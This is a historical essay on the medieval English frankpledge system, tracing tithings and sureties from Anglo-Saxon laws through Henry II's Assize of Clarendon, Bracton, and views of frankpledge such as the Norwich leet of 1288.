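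If a tithing was a place, Cnut's clause makes sense without group surety. A free man had to belong to a hundred and to a tithing, a smaller district within the hundred whose head led the chase after thieves. Cnut separately required him to have a surety, which would hardly have been necessary if the tithing had been the surety. Edgar and Æthelred had written as though each man found his own surety. The villages that each formed a single tithing in the thirteenth century, such as Spernal in Warwickshire, could then be descended from the older territorial tithings.

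On this account the Normans joined two English institutions by making the tithing act as surety for its members. William certainly liked English institutions that brought him power or money. Maitland thought that William kept the old legal terms because they defined his rights as king, and that he combined whatever favoured the ruler in Normandy with whatever favoured the king in England.

Neighbours may also have looked like safer sureties than lords. Hudson recounts a quarrel from between 1086 and 1094, in which two men living under the abbot of Burton ran off to a village belonging to Count Roger the Poitevin. The abbot seized the crops in their barns to make them come back. Roger threatened to kill him, sent peasants and knights to carry off the abbey's grain, and had its fields laid waste. The abbot's knights fought the count's men against the abbot's orders. No tithing or surety appears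 in the story, which comes from a saint's life in which the two runaways drop dead soon afterwards. Still, a king who relied on lords to hand over their men had to deal with some who, like Roger, might resist by force.

Wormald argued against Maitland for an earlier date. Hudson observes that Frederick Pollock and Maitland's *History of English Law* did not examine where frankpledge came from. Maitland was fairly sure, however, that tithings had no duty to accuse their own members until Henry II gave them one in 1166. Wormald thought that they had this duty before the Conquest, and that they also had to make good what their members stole.

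Wormald based his argument on links between successive laws. Cnut's clauses on sureties came from Æthelred's code for the English part of his kingdom, which imposed death on distrusted men who could find no surety. Æthelred issued a companion code at Wantage for the Danish-settled east midlands, where twelve leading thegns of each district swore to accuse and arrest men with many charges against them. Wormald took the two codes as parts of one system for making neighbourhoods deal with habitual offenders. Boys joining a tithing in the thirteenth century took the same kind of oath against theft that Cnut had required of everyone over twelve. Cnut's oath went back to one that King Edmund had imposed in the 940s, which included a duty not to hide another man's breach of it, and before that to the "oath and pledge" in the laws of Alfred, who reigned from 871 to 899. Wormald considered a promise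 not to cover up for criminals "not a lot different from swearing to denounce them".

The oaths also help explain why a king might punish a thief's neighbours. If every man had sworn loyalty to the king and sworn off theft at the same time, a thief had broken faith with the king, and so had anyone who shielded him. Wormald imagines a cattle thief called Ælfric, whose tithing tires of paying for his raids and hands him over to the king's reeve to hang. A few generations later, the heads of the frankpledges denounce his great-grandson William to Henry II's judges, and he too is hanged, after more dignified proceedings.

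The laws Wormald cites are good evidence that Anglo-Saxon kings wanted neighbours to accuse criminals and stop protecting them. They are much weaker evidence that a tithing paid for a member who fled. The only tithing that does so in his argument belongs to an imaginary man, Ælfric. Æthelred's code makes the surety and the lord pay, and Cnut never added the tithing. The *Leges Henrici*, written about 1115, treats Cnut's "tithing" as the frankpledge of its own day, and Liebermann read it the same way. Its writer was much closer to Cnut than any modern historian, but he was used to seeing tithings counted twice a year and could easily have assumed they always had been.

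### Alfred and the golden bracelets

William of Malmesbury, a monk who finished a history of the English kings in about 1125, credited the whole system to Alfred. He wrote that Alfred set up the hundreds and tithings and required every law-abiding Englishman to belong to one of each. An accused man had to find sureties in his hundred and tithing, and if he fled, everyone in both owed the king a fine. According to William, the country became so peaceful that Alfred had golden bracelets hung up at crossroads and nobody dared to take them.

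Most historians have dismissed this. William Stubbs, who edited Malmesbury's history in the 1880s, was contemptuous of it, and so was Morris. Wormald thinks Maitland went along with them partly because he was then editing *The Mirror of Justices*, a fanciful late thirteenth-century law book whose author greatly admired Alfred as a lawgiver. Maitland also disliked the patriotic habit of tracing every English institution to a native hero.

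Wormald was willing to give Malmesbury more credit. Malmesbury was the only twelfth-century historian who certainly read the Anglo-Saxon codes, and his Old English was better than any modern scholar's, so he may have understood brief, obscure clauses that modern readers cannot. But Alfred's surviving laws do not mention tithings. The first detailed account of groups of ten comes from the London guild in the reign of Alfred's grandson Athelstan, and the guild's members did not pay for one another's thefts. In his own time, Malmesbury could have seen everybody fined when one man fled. His story may well have some basis in Alfred's "oath and pledge".

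### What would settle the question

A record from before 1066 of nine men paying because the tenth had fled would prove Wormald and Liebermann largely right. Nobody has found one, and the hundred courts that would have handled such a case did not write down their judgments. A dated order from William telling tithings to act as sureties would prove Morris largely right, but nobody has found that either. Without such evidence, historians could still make progress on the narrower question of what people in the 1020s meant by a tithing, since Liebermann's reading of Cnut depends on it being a group of men and Morris's on it being a district.

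The geography of frankpledge is weak evidence for when sureties and tithings were joined. The system did not at first reach eight northern and border counties, but neither Cnut nor William governed the far north as firmly as the south, so its absence there is about as likely whether it began with Cnut's law for all England or after the Conquest. The texts do support the view that both parts of the system were English, that hundred courts were counting tithings by about 1115, and that by the middle of the twelfth century some writers believed a tithing had to clear itself or pay. The two duties most likely came together between Cnut's law and the *Leges Henrici*. Within that period, the years after the Conquest are the better guess, because no code before 1066 mentions payment by a tithing.

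## How a tithing answered for its members, 1166 to about 1290

English sheriffs already knew what a view of frankpledge was by 1166. In his new orders against criminals that year, Henry II mentioned the view without explaining it and told landowners to stop obstructing it. Over the next 125 years, royal judges made the tithing's liability routine.

### Henry II's orders at Clarendon

Historians call these orders the Assize of Clarendon, after the royal hunting lodge near Salisbury where Henry issued them, probably in February. "Assize" here means a set of instructions to royal officers. The text survives only through chroniclers. H. G. Richardson and G. O. Sayles thought it was a private summary of judicial reforms, but most modern scholars have criticised or rejected that view, according to *The Assizes of Clarendon and Northampton* (Douglas and Greenaway, 1981).

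Henry required twelve men from every hundred and four from every vill to swear whether anyone in their district had been known as a robber, murderer or thief, or had sheltered one, since Henry became king in 1154. The sheriff arrested the people they named and sent them to the ordeal of water. A man who failed lost a foot, and when Henry revised the rules at Northampton in 1176, he added the loss of the right hand. Even a man who passed had to leave the kingdom if his neighbours thought badly enough of him. Anyone who heard that the jurors had named him therefore had good reason to flee, including an innocent man who was unpopular. The new accusations were of little use unless somebody could bring the accused to court.

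Clause 9 of *The Assize of Clarendon (1166)* ordered that all men "be placed under sureties". Nobody, inside a castle or outside it, could keep the sheriff off their land when he came to view the frankpledges. Henry added that this applied "even in the honour of Wallingford", a great lordship that he had taken from its holder and kept in the royal family. The honour still received some separate treatment. Cooper notes that in 1241 the judges sitting at Oxford also appeared at Wycombe on 4 May to hear excuses for absence from litigants on its Oxfordshire and Buckinghamshire lands.

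Clause 10 dealt with towns, where people came and went more easily. A townsman could keep men in his house or on his land only if they were in frankpledge or he undertook to bring them before the king's judge when summoned. Thirteenth-century lawyers applied the same rule to the whole country, so that either the householder or the tithing had to answer for each man.

Other clauses were meant to make it harder for fugitives to hide. Only people in boroughs could lodge a stranger, and only for one night, unless he or his horse fell ill. If he stayed longer, officers were to arrest both him and his host, and to hold the stranger until his lord stood surety for him or he found sureties of his own. The milder Northampton version allowed a host in any town or village to keep a stranger longer if he was willing to answer for him, but the guest had to leave by day, in front of the neighbours. Sheriffs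 also had to list everyone who had fled their counties and give the lists to the judges, who could then have the fugitives sought throughout England.

Henry ordered men to enrol and sheriffs to check that they had, but he did not state in either version what a tithing would owe if one of its members ran away. The evidence for the penalty comes from the rolls of his successors' judges.

### Who had to be in a tithing

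The fullest statement of the law is in *Bracton*, a thirteenth-century Latin treatise on the laws and customs of England. It is named after Henry de Bracton, a royal judge who died in 1268 and was long credited with writing all of it. According to the Latin text in Harvard Law School Library's *Bracton Online*, every man, free or serf, was or ought to be either in frankpledge or in somebody's mainpast, the household for which a master answered.

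Bracton then exempts any man who had something to serve in place of a frankpledge, such as high rank, holy orders or a freehold (land that he held as a free tenant and could defend in the king's court). In a city, a house or other property that he could not carry away could serve instead. The king's officers could seize a freeholder's land if he did not appear, so the land served as his surety. This left the tithings with much the same landless men who had worried Athelstan.

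Bracton also excused anyone who moved from place to place and had no settled home. This fits badly with excusing people because they had something to lose, since such a man had very little. Neighbours probably could not sensibly answer for someone who would be gone in a week, and Henry's lodging rules had already put the risk on whoever took him in. Being excused did the traveller little good, as Thomas of Lyminge found in 1220.

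Boys under twelve and women of any age were outside frankpledge because, in the Harvard Law School Library's translation of Bracton, they were not "under the law". For the same reason, no court could outlaw them. If a woman fled after a felony, the court "waived" her instead, which meant that the king abandoned her and gave her no more protection than an outlaw. At twelve, a boy swore the oath against theft at the view of frankpledge.

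Whether free men had to belong to a tithing varied from place to place. Clerks in Staffordshire sometimes noted that a man was not in frankpledge "because free", while Norwich enrolled fully free citizens in its tithings. Bracton exempts the freeholder in one passage and the free man in another. Kings also granted charters that exempted the tenants of a favoured lord or church from tithings and frankpledge.

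Bracton's rules on joining and leaving a tithing protected the king's interest. The head of a tithing could admit anyone he liked but could not expel a man at will. Nor could a man leave at will once he had joined the tithing or followed the hue (the chase after a criminal) with it. Without these rules, a tithing could have expelled a thief just before it became liable for him, or a thief could have left just before stealing.

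Most men in tithings were villeins, and their lord or his steward generally decided which tithing they joined. The members had little say, although a chief pledge sometimes paid his lord a few pence to have a man removed from his tithing, presumably because he expected trouble from him. Some tithings did choose their own heads. The Hundred Rolls, the record of a national inquiry early in Edward I's reign, include a complaint from Kent that somebody had seized a man's goods to make him head a group that had not elected him.

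### Masters and their households

A man's mainpast (from the Latin *manupastus*, "fed by the hand") was his household, whose members were also known by an old English term, "loaf-eaters". Bracton includes those who received food and clothing from him and those who received food and wages, such as hired servants. If one of them committed an offence, the master had to bring him to justice or pay the penalty himself.

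Bracton repeats a rule from the *Leges Edwardi* that great lords answered for their own knights and household officers, who in turn answered for their squires and servants. In an earl's castle, for example, the earl might be surety for his baker, and the baker for the boy who worked under him.

Bracton repeats an old custom that a visitor was a stranger on the first night, a guest on the second, and a member of the host's household on the third. A master could not dismiss a servant until the man had cleared himself of any existing accusation. Athelstan had dealt with a similar problem by fining the new employer.

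Bracton also reports a narrower rule from the Herefordshire eyre of 1220–1, where Martin of Pattishall was the judge. A man answered for a member of his household only if the offender had come back to him after the crime, or he had taken the offender in again. He therefore paid for giving shelter, whereas under the general rule a master paid because the offender ate at his table, whatever the master himself had done. The Hereford rule may have been a local custom. The judges who amerced Robert of Chineham after his young son killed a girl gave only the boy's age and place in the household as their reasons.

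### Groups of ten, whole villages and the Kentish borgh

In much of England a tithing was a group of ten men, though some had twelve or more. Its leader was the chief pledge, or headborough. A large village would have several tithings, and the village as a whole, the vill, had to make sure that every man who lived there belonged to one. In these districts the tithing and the vill had separate duties, and the judges could amerce (fine) either.

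In the southernmost counties and some western ones, the tithing was a territory, usually the whole vill, though some vills contained several tithings. A village that was itself a tithing thereby met its duty to enroll everybody, and the head of the tithing was probably also the reeve in most cases. Newcomers did not have to be assigned to a group of ten. Each man answered for more people than he would have in such a group, some of whom he may hardly have known, but in a village of forty men he paid a much smaller share if one of them fled.

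In Kent a tithing was called a *borgh*, from the Old English *borh*, the surety of the tenth-century laws, but by Edward I's reign the word seems often to have meant a piece of land. The Kent returns in the Hundred Rolls record a murder "in the borgh of Patrixbourne", much as a clerk elsewhere would have written "in the village". The head of a borgh was the borsholder, or "elder of the borgh".

Some counties had no frankpledge. In the middle of the thirteenth century the men of Shropshire told the judges that nobody in their county was in a tithing. At the end of the century the jurors of Westmorland claimed that murder fines, tithings, frankpledge and mainpast did not exist north of the Trent and never had. The boundary was probably further north, but it is doubtful whether the system reached any part of the old kingdom of Northumbria. *Selected Rolls of the Chester City Courts* contrasts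 the Norwich court records, which mainly concern frankpledge, with those of Cheshire, where the tithing system was unknown.

The *Leges Edwardi* states that people in Yorkshire had frankpledge under another name, *tenmannetale*, or "count of ten men", but in every other source the word means a payment. Richard I, for example, used it in 1194 for a tax of two shillings on each carucate (a unit of ploughland). The *Leges* writer may have known the word and guessed its meaning from the number ten.

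### From the killing to the amercement

After a killing, the neighbours were supposed to give chase. In Harvard Law School Library's translation of Bracton, landholders swore that when they heard the hue and cry (the shouted alarm), they would gather their households and men, follow the trail across their own land and show it to their neighbours at the boundary. The Londoners of Athelstan's time had followed stolen cattle in the same way. One of the visiting judges' standard questions was whether anyone had let outlaws or burglars cross his land without pursuing them.

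If the chase failed, the accuser took the case to the county court. The accuser was normally a close relative of the victim, or the victim's lord, tenant or household member. In court, the accuser repeated the whole charge as though the missing man were present. The man had five months, or five sessions of the court, to appear. If nobody would prosecute, the county could outlaw him only on the judges' order, and it owed an amercement if it did so without one.

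After the fifth session the man was an outlaw who, in Bracton's phrase, bore the wolf's head. Anyone could kill him if he ran or fought back, but if he was taken alive, his life was in the king's hands. A man who came back within the five months could still have his trial, but he lost his goods "because of his flight", according to the Harvard Law School Library's translation. If he died before the trial, his heirs inherited his land even if he was guilty, but not his goods.

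Running away was treated as evidence of guilt, sometimes wrongly. In a royal letter that Harvard Law School Library also translates from Bracton, a man identified only as B. is accused of killing somebody's brother. Timid and frightened, he stays away from the trial. The jurors and vills suspect him mainly because he fled, and the county outlaws him. The brother then turns up alive. The letter does not mention a tithing, but the judges' ordinary rule would have made one liable for B.'s failure to appear, whether or not anybody had died.

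The Spernal case of 1221 shows how many people could be in trouble over one killing. Robert Wood's widow, Agnes, accused Thomas son of Hubert of the killing and five others of being his accomplices. She pursued the five at several sessions of the county court, but the county neither made them appear nor outlawed them. The judges refused to hear her accusation against Thomas because she had remarried and her new husband, Robert de Verdun, had not joined in it, so they asked a jury instead. Thomas would not accept a jury's verdict, but the twelve jurors declared him guilty, twenty-four knights agreed, and he was condemned to hang.

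The sheriff had to account to the king for Thomas's goods, which were worth 34s. 6d. according to *Judicial Records (1220-83)*. Four oxen were valued at 40s. in another roll in the collection, from 1236–7, so Thomas's goods were worth about three and a half oxen. The five accused accomplices had all fled. One, Henry, was also a son of Hubert, so probably Thomas's brother, and left no goods. Another, Michael, the reeve of Spernal, left goods worth 14s. If the reeve also headed the tithing at Spernal, as in some southern villages, Michael should have organised the search for the fugitives.

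The sheriff also faced judgment for leaving Thomas at large, and the county for not outlawing the five, in addition to Spernal's three penalties. None of the fugitives' goods went towards what the village owed. They would have done so under the *Leges Edwardi*, but by the thirteenth century the king took both the goods and the amercement.

In other cases somebody else paid for the missing man, depending on where he belonged.

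| What the judges learned about the missing man | Who owed the amercement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| He was in a tithing led by a chief pledge | The tithing | Walter son of Adam, Chalgrove |
| His whole village was the tithing | The village | Henry son of Hubert, Spernal |
| He was in his father's or master's household | The father or master | Adam son of Robert, Chineham |
| He was in no tithing, though he should have been | The village that had let him live there | John son of Adam, Hanborough |
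| He was a clerk in holy orders | Nobody | John son of Roger of Spain, London |

A village therefore gained nothing by leaving a man off the list to avoid answering for him.

Villages also paid for mistakes that had nothing to do with frankpledge. Simon of Coughton fell drunk from his horse at Alcester and died. Nobody was suspected, but Alcester was in mercy (liable to a fine) for not reporting the death, and Coughton for burying him before any official saw the body. The judges also charged the sheriff with the value of the horse, one mark (160 pence).

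At Ling in Somerset the village and the twelve jurors first accused Robert Young of killing Henry Lightfoot. They later admitted that Roger Baryl, the royal officer of the hundred, had urged them to do so, and they named Richard Goky instead. The judges sent Goky to hang, took Baryl into custody, and put the jurors and the village in mercy for the false accusation. They then pardoned the jurors, but the entry records no pardon for the village.

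### When the accused man came to court

A tithing owed nothing for a member it produced for trial. Spernal paid under frankpledge for the five who had fled, but not for Thomas, who had done the killing, because he was there to be tried.

The court could also put an accused man in his neighbours' charge while it looked into his case. In 1220 William Smallwood, who had killed and robbed a nobleman's chamberlain, accused a string of people of helping him. He claimed that Hugh the Large of Walthamstow had hidden two stolen horses in his chamber for eight days in return for six shillings, and that a woman at the inn had earned sixpence by carrying water to the horses so that nobody would see them. Hugh denied it and asked for the verdict of his neighbours. The court committed him to the vill of Walthamstow, which had to produce him when summoned, and it committed another of the accused, Nicholas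 of Trumpington, to the vill of Cheshunt in the same way. The sheriff was to take individual sureties for two others. Smallwood had to prove one of his accusations by combat, lost, and was hanged.

Unlike Athelstan's Londoners, thirteenth-century villagers got no reward for catching a man. They only avoided an amercement, and they might have to hand over a neighbour to be hanged. Henry II had told his sheriffs to receive arrested men "immediately and without delay", but a century later the Hundred Rolls contain complaints that sheriffs refused to take prisoners from villages without payment. Coroners also refused to let villagers bury their dead until they had paid.

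At Fosdyke in Lincolnshire, a criminal took refuge in the church. The villagers had to guard it until the coroner came, and they risked an amercement if the man escaped. The coroner would not come for less than a mark, and the township kept watch for forty days, "to its great damage" according to the record.

### How much the groups paid

The courts set amercements only after the case, so an entry can give the value of a dead man's goods to the penny without giving the amount his tithing owed. Cooper's edition of the 1241 Oxfordshire rolls prints the amercements as a separate list after the crown pleas. Neighbours might set the amount. In 1235, for example, the court ordered other vills to decide how much several vills should pay for helping a man take possession of land without waiting for the sheriff's officer.

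The king's accounts for 1166, the year of the Assize, record one of the larger penalties, four marks (640 pence) owed by the township of Maltby for ploughing up the king's highway. Only a group with some property could have been expected to pay that much. The villagers had presumably ploughed up the road together, so they deserved the penalty more than a tithing whose member had merely fled.

If the judges charged a tithing half a mark, or 80 pence, and the nine remaining members shared it equally, each would have owed about nine pence. One of Smallwood's accusations valued a blue cloak with a doeskin hood at the same half mark. In a village where all forty men belonged to one tithing, the other thirty-nine would have owed about twopence each. Either share was far lighter than the burden Æthelred had laid on a single surety, and money bought much more in his time.

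A village's total bill could still mount up, because one eyre covered several years and each failure had its own amercement. Villages also had to contribute to fines on the whole hundred or county, such as the murder fine. Some lords had charters that excused their tenants from these shared payments, and others claimed the privilege without a charter and withdrew their villages. The jurors of the 1270s repeatedly complained about this, because the hundred still owed the same sum and the remaining villages had to pay more.

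## What happened at a view of frankpledge

Before a judge could amerce a tithing for a fugitive, someone had to establish that the man belonged to it. *Britton* gives this task to the coroner, who asked the neighbours which tithing or household the fugitive came from and wrote the answer in his roll. The neighbours kept their knowledge of tithing membership up to date at the view of frankpledge, where they also made accusations. In most counties the sheriff held the view on his tourn, his round of the hundreds after Easter and after Michaelmas (29 September). Under Henry I, hundreds already met twice a year to count tithings, but the name "tourn" first appears in 1205.

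*Britton*, which dates from about 1290, describes a session step by step. It uses "tourn" only for the sheriff's session and "view of frankpledge" for those held by a lord, a town or one of the king's own hundreds. It adds that these other courts looked more closely for men without a tithing. Most people used the terms less strictly, and Magna Carta uses "view" for the sheriff's session too.

### The summons and the oaths

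The sheriff summoned all the free men and other landholders of the hundred, except clergy, members of religious orders and women. Vills sent their reeve and four men to speak for them, or tithings sent their chief pledges. Some places may have done both. Most of these spokesmen were villeins.

The sheriff chose twelve of the "most sage, lawful, and sufficient men" of the hundred, normally freeholders, who swore to present the truth. Everyone else then swore, in dozens and by townships, to report honestly to the twelve. The villagers made the accusations, and the twelve could reject them or add something the villagers had left out. The sheriff acted only on what the twelve endorsed.

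He also told the villagers to name in secret anyone whose offence was punishable by loss of life or limb. A suspect who heard his name read out might have fled before anyone could seize him, and his tithing would then have had to pay for his absence.

### The articles of the view

The sheriff next gave the twelve jurors a list of questions called the articles of the view, which varied from place to place. *Britton* has about forty articles for the tourn, and this selection gives an idea of their range.

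| Subject | Examples in *Britton* |
|---|---|
| Treason and felony | Forging the king's money, killing, arson, burglary, rape, outlaws who had come back |
| Dealing in stolen goods | Butchers who knowingly sold stolen meat, menders who altered stolen clothes |
| The hue and cry | Raising it without cause, or failing to follow it |
| Roads, water and boundaries | Blocked paths, diverted streams, boundary marks moved, marl pits dug in the road |
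| Food and trade | Bread and beer sold against the regulations, false weights and measures |
| Lesser violence and theft | Brawls, bloodshed, attacks on people in their homes, shearing other people's sheep at night |
| The king's rights | Treasure, wrecks, and gallows or pillories set up since the last tourn |
| Attendance | Anyone aged twelve or over who had not come |

Courts that held a "view" in *Britton*'s narrower sense also required the jurors to report whether all the chief pledges were present and had complete tithings, which men over twelve were outside a tithing, and who was housing them. The jurors also had to name suspicious vagrants who belonged to nobody's household.

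A shorter list entered the statute books as the Statute for View of Frankpledge, which an index of English statutes in the Maryland State Archives dates to 1325. It too begins with the attendance of the chief pledges and the enrolment of the men. It then covers walls, ditches, paths, bloodshed, ale, false measures and the theft of geese and hens. One article concerns men who sleep by day, stay up at night, and eat and drink well although they own nothing.

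### Arrests, repairs and amercements

When the twelve had heard the villagers, they gave the sheriff their presentments, or sworn accusations. They delivered those for felony privately and the rest in public. If a suspected felon was there, the sheriff's men seized him and took him to gaol. *Britton* makes an exception for a thief who was caught with the goods and whose victim had come to accuse him. If the victim proved the goods belonged to him, the court punished the thief at once, according to what he had taken.

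When suspects were absent, the twelve put their seals on the list and the sheriff went to look for them. He held them until royal judges came to try them, or bailed them if the law allowed it. He could not try them himself, because Magna Carta had forbidden sheriffs to hear pleas of the crown.

The sheriff could finish the petty cases the same day. A man accused of moving a boundary or blocking a stream had to answer immediately. If he refused or was absent, the sheriff sent the twelve jurors to put things back as they had been, provided the damage had happened since the last tourn. A man who claimed the jurors had accused him wrongly could sue any or all of them in the county court, but he owed them damages if he lost.

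The sheriff then put the petty offenders in mercy, along with everyone who should have come but had not. At a view, each chief pledge who had not brought his whole tithing owed an amercement, unless the missing member had died. Any man who should have been in a tithing but was not also owed one, as did the master of the household he lived in.

Writers disagreed about who was the judge. *Britton* has Edward I declare that the suitors, the men who owed attendance, should hold the court at tourns and views. But according to a law report from the early 1290s, the bailiff who presided at a leet had royal authority for the day and gave judgment himself.

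Two or more of the suitors set the amounts of amercements (money penalties) on oath. Magna Carta limited what they could take. Under the 1217 version, a free man kept his livelihood, a merchant his merchandise, and a villein his tools, seed corn and animals (Thomson and Sharples, *Magna Carta Libertatum*, 2011).

*Britton* describes the admission of new members last. A boy who had turned twelve, or a newcomer to the district, found pledges to guarantee that he would come to court whenever necessary. He swore to be "faithful and loyal" to the king and to oppose any harm to the king that he knew of. The court then handed him over to his pledges, and the clerk wrote down his name and theirs. Unlike Cnut's oath, which was entirely about theft, this one does not mention it.

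### The clause of 1217

The tourn gave sheriffs many chances to make money. Some held extra sessions because each one gave them more absentees to amerce. One sheriff held the tourn in Northumberland, where it was new, and collected money from those who failed to come. Others rented out their hundreds to bailiffs, who kept the fees and amercements. When a sheriff raised the rent, his bailiff recovered the money from the villagers.

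Henry III's guardians added a clause on local courts when they reissued Magna Carta in November 1217. Historians usually number it 42, although it is 39 in Thomson and Sharples. The clause barred sheriffs and bailiffs from making their tourn through a hundred more than twice a year, after Easter and after Michaelmas, and required them to hold it in the customary place. They were to hold the view of frankpledge only at the Michaelmas session.

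The clause also gave the view two purposes, keeping the peace and keeping the tithings whole. The sheriff was to "seek no occasions", meaning he could not use the session as a pretext for extra charges. He could take only what sheriffs used to take for the view under Henry II, who had died in 1189. The guardians accepted that he would charge for counting the tithings, and only tried to stop him charging more. They did not state the old sum, so a village that complained had to rely on the memory of men who had been adults nearly thirty years before.

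Great men also wanted to be excused from coming. Henry III's baronial opponents made rules on exemptions in the middle of the thirteenth century, and the king's side kept those rules in the Statute of Marlborough in 1267. *Britton* accordingly excuses prelates, earls and barons from the amercement for absence. It also excuses men who owned a house in the hundred but did not usually live there.

The sheriffs' exactions continued. In Edward I's reign, people still complained that bailiffs paid too much for their hundreds and made up the difference by extortion.

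### Lords who held their own view

The 1217 clause also promised every man the liberties he had enjoyed under Henry II or had acquired since. For many lords these included the right to hold the view for their own tenants, which kept the sheriff away. In Wiltshire in 1265, the king held sixteen and a half of the thirty-nine hundreds, and other people held the rest. In thirteen of the hundreds, the lord claimed to exclude the sheriff's tourn altogether.

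Some lords had clear charters for holding the view. King John, for example, allowed the monks of Norwich to hold it in their own court, with a royal officer present and no outsiders among their men. Far more lords had no document and claimed the right by prescription, on the grounds that they and their predecessors had always held the view. East Anglians called such a court a leet, and by the end of the thirteenth century people elsewhere were using the word too.

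The lord's steward put the same articles to the jurors as the sheriff did, and sent suspected felons on to the royal judges. But the steward's jurors were often the chief pledges, so the men who reported on their own tithings also endorsed the reports, and no separate jury of twelve freeholders checked them.

A private view could cover tenants spread across several villages. The prior of the Hospitallers, a military religious order, held the whole vill of Whitwell in Rutland, twelve tenants at Uppingham and a few more in other villages. He held a view for them all twice a year, at Whitwell and Uppingham. One of his men might live next door to someone who reported to a different court.

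Lords who held a view usually also enforced the assize of ale, a national scale that tied the price of ale to the price of grain. In *Britton*'s example, a penny bought two gallons in a town and three in the country when wheat cost 36 to 40 pence a quarter (eight bushels), barley 20 to 24 pence and oats 16 pence. Grain prices changed constantly and there were many brewers, so somebody had nearly always broken the rule.

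### By what warrant

Edward I's lawyers regarded the view as a royal right that a subject could hold only by the king's grant. From 1278 his judges asked lords *quo warranto*, "by what warrant", they exercised such rights. According to *Britton*, everybody who claimed such rights had to appear at the start of the eyre with a written list of them. The sheriff seized any right nobody had claimed, and its holder had to explain himself to get it back.

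Earl John de Warenne gave the best-remembered answer when the judges asked for his warrant. In the chronicler Walter of Guisborough's account, retold in *Procedural Innovation and Institutional Change in Medieval English Manorial Courts* (1992), the earl held up a rusty old sword and said that his ancestors had conquered their lands with it. He added that the king had not conquered England alone, since his forefathers had been the king's partners.

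Some disputes were about the wording of a charter. The bishop of Winchester produced one that freed his lands from frankpledge and argued that it entitled him to hold the view. The king's lawyer replied that being excused from a duty did not give a lord the right to run the court that enforced it. The bishop's reading had some precedent, because kings had often rewarded lords by telling sheriffs to leave their land alone, and somebody still had to punish offenders there. The judges postponed their decision, and did the same when the Hospitallers and the prior of Coventry faced similar arguments.

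The king's lawyers also argued that only the lord of a whole vill could hold a view, and that he needed at least twelve tithings so that twelve chief pledges could swear to any accusation. The prior's arrangements in Rutland would not have met the first requirement. These arguments sometimes succeeded, but small and scattered views remained common. In 1290 Edward conceded the main point by accepting the claim of anyone who could prove continuous use since Richard I became king in 1189.

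A lord could still lose the right to hold a view by running it badly. He had to keep a pillory and a tumbrel, a cart or stool for shaming offenders in public. *Britton* called for the king to seize the right from a lord who lacked them. The king's lawyers often complained that lords repeatedly took money from offenders who should have been put in the pillory.

### Norwich in February 1288

Norwich held its own leets under the city's bailiffs. William Hudson's *Leet jurisdiction in the city of Norwich* (1892) prints presentments and amercements from the city's rolls for 1288 to 1391. *Presentments in the Norwich leet court*, in the Online Reference Book for Medieval Studies (ORB), translates some of the earliest, from a session for the Berstreet district on 8 February 1288.

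The day began with the choice of twelve jurors from among the chief pledges. Geoffrey de Howe lost his place, apparently because he had been harbouring a man who was in no tithing. William Calf refused to take the oath and was put in mercy (made liable to a fine) for contempt of the bailiffs, then changed his mind and swore. His reluctance is understandable, since jurors had to inform on their neighbours and could be fined if they left anything out.

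Five of the entries that follow concern enrolment. Three name men who were not in a tithing, and two concern householders accused of sheltering such men, in one case for two years. At least six entries report that somebody had drawn blood. The jurors accused all the brewers of breaking the assize of ale, and all the fishermen and poulterers of buying before the market opened. They reported two dunghills, including Roger Beumund's, which was "extremely unpleasant". They also reported an encroachment eighteen feet long and three inches wide, and a religious recluse who had blocked a crossing over a stream called the Cockey.

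They also reported people whose appearance or behaviour seemed suspicious. Henry de Caumbys was reported because he dressed well, nobody knew how he paid for his clothes, and he was always wandering about at night. The same suspicion appears in the statute of 1325.

The leet could punish a man for being outside a tithing, or a householder for taking him in, but it did not fine a tithing when one of its members fled. The royal judges in the eyre imposed that collective penalty, on which frankpledge depended, and none of the Berstreet entries records one.

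In 1217 the sheriff was to make sure that the peace was kept and the tithings were maintained. By about 1290 *Britton* listed dozens of other matters, and the Norwich jurors spent most of their time on these. A leet could settle only petty cases, and cases about ale and dunghills came up every year, but once a boy had joined a tithing he needed no further attention unless he moved or got into trouble.

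Some of the apparent change may be due to the records. *Manorial courts in England before 1250* (Stocks, 1998) dates the earliest surviving rolls of lords' manor courts to 1246, so nobody can compare the Norwich session with one from the 1170s, when villagers may already have been complaining about one another's ditches. But the leet certainly outgrew its original purpose. The University of Nottingham's guide to manorial records describes a court that checked the working of frankpledge, tried assaults and breaches of the ale rules, and might elect the constables.

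### What a view earned

One source of income from a view was a customary payment from the members of the tithings, often a penny a head, known as the tithing penny or frankpledge penny. It was due even if nobody had done anything wrong. At that rate, a village of forty men owed 3s. 4d. a year.

The tithing penny was a small sum, but men paid it every year. A man would have paid about seven pence between one eyre and the next. If his tithing then owed half a mark for a runaway, his share would have been about nine pence. A man in a quiet village probably paid more in tithing pennies than in amercements for fugitives.

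The amercements from the day's cases made up the rest of the income. John Engaine held the manors of Gidding and Dillington from the abbot of Ramsey, and the two lords divided the proceeds there. On the day of the view, the abbot's bailiff handed the articles to John's steward and took two shillings, equal to the tithing pennies of twenty-four men. John kept whatever was left.

In Norwich, fines in the roll of amercements for 1288–9 ranged from 12 pence to 6s. 8d. (half a mark). The lightest were for being outside a tithing, raising the hue, or failing as a juror to report an offence, and the heaviest were for serious market offences. For comparison, the Berstreet jurors valued a stolen surcoat at 12 pence. At the minimum fine, their five enrolment cases would have brought the city five shillings in total, and a single trader who bought up goods to raise the price might have owed more than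 that.

The bailiffs adjusted fines to the offender's circumstances. One man owed two shillings because he had married while outside a tithing, which presumably made him a settled adult with no excuse for not belonging to one. They cancelled some fines because the offenders were poor, so the sums in a court roll can overstate what a court received.

### Police court or source of income

Many details of the Norwich rolls suggest that the bailiffs valued the leet for the money it raised. The jurors complained that the alderman of the city's tanners' guild settled disputes between members, which deprived the bailiffs of fines. They also reported a wounded man and his wife, who had raised the hue, after the families made peace without going to court. Above all, the court fined every brewer at each session but never stopped any of them brewing, so the fines were in effect a licence fee. ORB suggests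 that the brewers may have treated them as a cost of doing business.

Lords treated the view as property, sharing out its proceeds, defending it in court and passing it to their heirs. But the records exaggerate this side of it. Mulholland (2022), in *Trials in manorial courts in late medieval England*, points out that manor court rolls were primarily financial records, because the income went to the lord, and the steward or bailiff who compiled them was less interested in how the court worked. A clerk had to write down a fine of twelve pence but had no need to describe the argument that persuaded a boy to join a tithing.

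Part of the evidence that the view served as policing is that it dealt with cases that usually earned the lord nothing. When jurors named a killer or a burglar, the lord had to hand him over to the king's judges, and the king normally took a convicted felon's goods unless the lord had a separate grant of them. A court run purely for income would have had little reason to pursue such men, yet felonies came first in the articles. The Norwich bailiffs also gave up fines when they found an accusation baseless, and in one case they fined the chief pledge who had made it.

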